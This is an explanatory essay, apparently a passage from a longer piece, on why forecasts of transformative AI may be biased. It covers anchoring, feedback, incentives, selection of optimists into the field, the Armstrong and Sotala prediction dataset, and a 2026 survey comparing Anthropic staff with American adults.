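Moving away from a starting number takes effort, so it can be sensible to stop early. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, gives the example of pricing a four-bedroom house by starting from what the three-bedroom house next door sold for. He cites an argument by Griffiths and colleagues (2015) that estimating this way can be "resource-rational", meaning it is the best strategy once we account for the effort of thinking.

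Suppose a forecaster's starting date is 20 years too late, and each hour of work closes half of the remaining gap. The first hour makes her forecast 10 years more accurate, the second 5 years and the third 2.5. If an hour of her time is worth 4 years of accuracy to her, she should stop after two hours, with her forecast still 5 years too late. If the forecast mattered more to her, and an hour was worth only 2 years of accuracy, she should work a third hour and finish 2.5 years too late. So if limited effort causes anchoring, more time and higher stakes should bring forecasts closer to what the evidence warrants.

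The evidence that anchoring comes from too little time or effort is mixed. Collins reviews an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which online workers used an AI model's advice to predict whether students would pass a class. Workers who had 25 seconds rejected the model's wrong advice more often than those who had 10. But Collins notes that the effect was barely significant, and he objects to calling the workers biased, because the researchers had told them the model was 85 percent accurate when its accuracy on the test cases was only 58 percent. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, paying people did not reduce anchoring. And the median skeptic in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk worked for 80 hours, so a lack of time is a poor explanation for why the skeptics hardly changed their forecasts.

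Forecasters who have published a date may keep it to avoid admitting a mistake. If so, they should revise more readily in an anonymous survey than under their own names. Daniel Kokotajlo's record shows little sign of this reluctance. Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median date for AGI in 2018 as 2070. By 2025 he had co-written a scenario in which AGI arrives four decades sooner than that. After that scenario had publicly associated him with a year, he moved his date later and then earlier again. He is only one forecaster, though, and his readers may admire people who change their minds.

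Forecasters of transformative AI also get almost no feedback. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) lists conditions under which psychologists have found that experts judge well, such as repetitive tasks, problems they can break into parts, and quick feedback. Forecasting AI timelines meets hardly any of these conditions. A lack of feedback lets mistakes persist, whatever their cause, but it doesn't push forecasts toward early or late dates.

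If forecasters lack feedback, practice on questions that resolve should help. An organiser could give a random half of a panel a year of scored questions about near-term AI, then compare how far the two halves move their long-range dates after the same news. The training might not carry over, because Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which takes work and money, from progress that needs new insights. People predict grind fairly well, but insights are harder to predict, and mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Questions about next year's AI test scores would mostly train people to predict grind.

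The last cause is that a forecaster's career or funding can depend on the date they predict. A researcher gains attention by predicting AI soon enough to matter, and avoids embarrassment by choosing a date late enough that she will be "safely retired" when it passes, as Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?* (2012) puts it. If this incentive shapes forecasts, older researchers should predict shorter waits, since a 60-year-old can predict AI within ten years and expect to be retired by then. If funding shapes forecasts, they should change when people change employers or funders.

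### Is AI always 15 to 25 years away?

Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. They used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected. Ninety-five of them gave some kind of date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. Of the 62 predictions that he and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34 percent) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39 percent) they attributed to non-experts. They called the result for experts "weak evidence" of a preference for that range.

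The peak at 15 to 25 years is weak evidence partly because Armstrong chose that range after seeing the data. He set out to check the stereotype that people predict AI in 20 to 30 years, found that it didn't quite fit, and noticed that 15 to 25 did. Most sets of predictions will have a peak somewhere. His method may also have enlarged this one, because he recorded a range as its midpoint. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that under this rule, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded 50 years apart. Likewise, "within 40 years" could have been recorded as a prediction of AI in 20.

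Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the idea that people predict exciting technologies will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to benefit. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 (22 percent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. In AI Impacts' edited version of the data, age had almost no correlation with the predicted wait (r = −0.017). If people aimed for the end of their lives, or for just after retirement, each extra year of age should shorten the wait by about a year, and the correlation would be strongly negative. The result therefore also counts against the "safely retired" explanation. It doesn't rule out a simpler motive suggested by a commenter on Armstrong's post, that people choose a date far enough away for others to forget the prediction, which could produce the same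 wait at any age.

Two of the paper's other findings have not held up. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts and non-experts make nearly identical predictions, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this result came from misreading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they thought marked experts seems to have recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. As a result, five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups.

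Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of work the forecasters did. The table gives his results, along with AI Impacts' medians for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
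| Other people | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong still saw a preference for predicting AI in 10 to 25 years in every group except "other people", but he described the data as "incredibly sparse". The medians for futurists and "other people" are each based on six predictions.

The second mistake concerned 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala found that these failed predictions had put AI about as many years away as the whole set did, and suggested that recent forecasters were probably making the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three sets of 10-year predictions have failed, but only two sets of 20-year predictions and one set of 30-year predictions have.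 Ten-year predictions then make up half of the failures, although they were a third of all predictions. So if the failures look like the whole set, the older and newer predictions must have differed.

AI Impacts compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found that the predicted wait for AI was similar in both groups. This would suggest habit if forecasters should have learned something in the meantime, but the expected wait would also stay the same if the chance of success were the same every year. Most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, so the comparison provides little evidence about the long run. AI Impacts thinks there is weak evidence that people predict AI a certain number of years away because that distance is exciting and hard to check.

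More recent forecasts don't stay a fixed number of years away. In ESPAI, the median wait for HLMI was 45 years in 2016, 24 in 2023 and about 17 in December 2024. Only the last two fall between 15 and 25, so someone who saw just those rounds might think the forecast is always 15 to 25 years away and miss that the wait had shrunk by more than half since 2016. On Metaculus, the date for the first general AI system was about 18 years away in October 2022 and four to six years away in July 2026. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. Most of these leaders will probably still be working when those dates pass, so they can't be choosing dates to avoid being held to account, although they may have other reasons to prefer early ones.

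### People who expect AI soon become the experts

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that experts' forecasts will be earlier than those of randomly chosen people who had learned the same facts. A person's timeline depends on their knowledge of AI and on everything else that influences them, such as general optimism. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into the field, and those who think human-level AI is close are more likely to work on AGI. The argument applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgment, as most AI timelines do.

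AI Impacts estimated the size of this selection bias from the gaps between groups' forecasts. The median forecast from AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers, which was several decades earlier than the median from people outside the field. Selection would produce gaps in this direction, so AI Impacts reasoned that the bias was probably no larger than the gaps. It attributed most of each gap to the smaller group, because removing a few optimists from a large population hardly changes its average.

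This reasoning gives an upper limit on the bias, but AI Impacts describes the bias itself as "roughly decades". It also acknowledges that AGI researchers may predict earlier dates because they know more, and that this explanation is hard to rule out. A single figure also summarizes the gap between the groups poorly. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that AGI researchers' predictions were about five years earlier than those of other AI researchers among the most optimistic members of each group, and at least sixty years earlier among the least optimistic.

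A simple model shows how strong selection would have to be. Suppose that informed people's dates would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years, about the spread among ESPAI respondents who named a year for HLMI. The tenth of them who are keenest on AI enter the field. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so if keenness has a correlation of $\rho$ with expecting AI early, the field's average date is too early by

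$$\rho\times 1.755\times 20 \approx 35\rho\ \text{years}$$

A correlation of 0.1 makes the field's forecasts three or four years too early, and 0.5 makes them about 18 years too early. A 20-year bias would take a correlation of 0.57, which is high given that people also choose careers for the pay, the mathematics or the city. The spread among people who never entered the field may be wider than 20 years, which would increase the bias.

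People who expect AI soon often reply that outsiders are biased toward late dates. Outsiders may fear sounding like cranks, want to seem like sober skeptics, or know little about how fast technology has changed in the past. Funders may also be generalists who give too little weight to specialists' arguments. If this is right, part of the gap between experts' and outsiders' forecasts comes from outsiders' errors. AI Impacts allows for some excess pessimism among outsiders, but only because optimists leave to join the field. Its upper limit on this selection effect also assumes that little pushes experts toward later dates. If AI researchers fear ridicule too, they may report later dates than they believe, and the gap would understate the selection effect.

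People who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a forecast, so selection continues after people join the field. AI Impacts compared public statements with seven surveys of people who hadn't volunteered their views. Three surveys had medians 7 to 23 years later than the statements, one had a median two years earlier, and three had medians within the range of the statements. AI Impacts estimated the difference at around a decade, but the two groups were only roughly similar.

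Early forecasts may show the same thing. All six pre-1980 statements in the dataset predicted AI in less than 30 years. Yet when Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in that period, their median answer was 50 years, although he seems to have offered them no option between 20 and 50. Armstrong also notes that early skeptics tended to call AI impossible, an answer that a graph of predicted dates leaves out.

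Surveys have their own selection problem, because people decide whether to answer. A reader of *2022 AI expert survey results* asked whether MIRI's logo, prominent in the survey, had influenced who took part. The reply was that there were no data on selection bias and no obvious way to measure it. One could offer a random group of invited researchers much more money to respond. If more of them answered and they gave later dates, that would mean the usual respondents expect transformative AI sooner than invited researchers in general.

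Selection could explain why one group gives earlier dates than another, but not why individuals revise too little. Suppose an optimist gives HLMI by 2040 a 40 percent chance and a pessimist gives it 10 percent. Both then see evidence that is three times as likely if HLMI will arrive by 2040 as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the optimist should move to 67 percent and the pessimist to 25. The gap between them grows from 30 to 42 points, even though both updated correctly. A lasting disagreement between experts and the public is therefore poor evidence that either side is stubborn.

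### Anthropic's staff and the public

A recent survey shows how hard it is to separate selection from other explanations. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with American adults. Ninety-one percent of employees and 39 percent of adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 1,334 employees answered an internal poll in August 2026, and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults that month. Among another 7,613 adults Morning Consult surveyed in September, the figure was 44 percent.

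The survey also bears on transformative AI, as distinct from a Nobel-level discovery. The researchers used an economic model to estimate the US growth in 2030 implied by people's answers. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report, gives medians of 5.4 percent for the public and 17.1 percent for staff. The staff figure is above the 15 percent that the XPT's organisers used to define transformative AI. However, they applied that threshold to the world economy, and the employees didn't forecast the growth figure themselves.

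Selection would produce this gap because people who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to join an AI company. Inside knowledge would also produce it, because staff often try models before release, have larger budgets for AI tools, and see what heavy use looks like. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working about six times as many hours as the employees who directed them, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Financial interest would produce it too, since Anthropic sells AI and plans to offer its shares to the public, and employees who own shares would gain if investors expected rapid progress.

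Anthropic staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do today. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought a current system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten staff expected AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38 percent of the public. TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access explained the gap, it should also affect people's judgments of current AI. However, staff who have used several unreleased models in a row may have learned mainly how fast models improve, which would affect their forecasts more than their view of current AI. The answers would also fit a selection effect, in which Anthropic attracts people who are optimistic about progress, since such people don't necessarily overrate current AI.

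Experience with AI may explain some of the gap. Among people who had never used AI, 28 percent expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The figure was 56 percent among Americans who regularly use AI at work and 96 percent among Anthropic staff. The odds of expecting this are about 3 times as high for regular users as for people who have never used AI, and about 19 times as high for staff as for regular users. Even if using AI at work caused all of the difference between the first two groups, most of the gap would remain. It may not have caused that difference, because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to try it.

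In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the researchers conclude that staff and the public have had different experiences of AI but don't hold different theories of the labor market. The answers support the claim about theories better than the claim about experience. The two groups could reason alike about jobs and still disagree about AI because the staff were already optimistic when they applied.

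Anthropic could learn more about what causes the gap by surveying new employees on their first day and again a year later. If the cause is selection, the gap should already be there on the first day. If it is inside knowledge, the gap should grow, especially among staff who work with unreleased models. If it is financial interest, the gap should be larger among people who hold more shares than others in similar jobs. The forecast for 2027 will also be a test. If AI can carry out and publish a study on its own by then, the staff will have been right about something most of the public doubted. That would favor inside knowledge, although optimists will also look well informed whenever progress is fast.

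### Which causes have support from AI timelines

Selection has the most direct support. AGI researchers give earlier dates than other AI researchers, and dates in public statements are earlier than those in survey answers, as we would expect from selection. But the samples are small and old, and expertise could also explain either difference. Nobody has followed people from before they entered the field, so the bias could be a few years or a few decades.

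The best evidence on whether incentives shape timelines is the lack of a link between forecasters' ages and how long they expect to wait, which counts against the idea that researchers aim for a date just after they retire. It is reasonable to suspect that funding and share ownership affect forecasts, but this effect hasn't been measured. AI forecasters clearly lack feedback, but the effect of this on their dates is inferred from other kinds of expert judgment. The evidence that people stay close to an anchor because moving away from it takes effort comes from experiments on unrelated questions. The idea that forecasters stick to their public predictions to protect their reputations rests mostly on general reasoning about public figures.

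The remedies differ as well. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. That would reduce the influence of money, but an independent institute that hired its forecasters from AI laboratories could still employ people who chose the field because they expected transformative AI soon.
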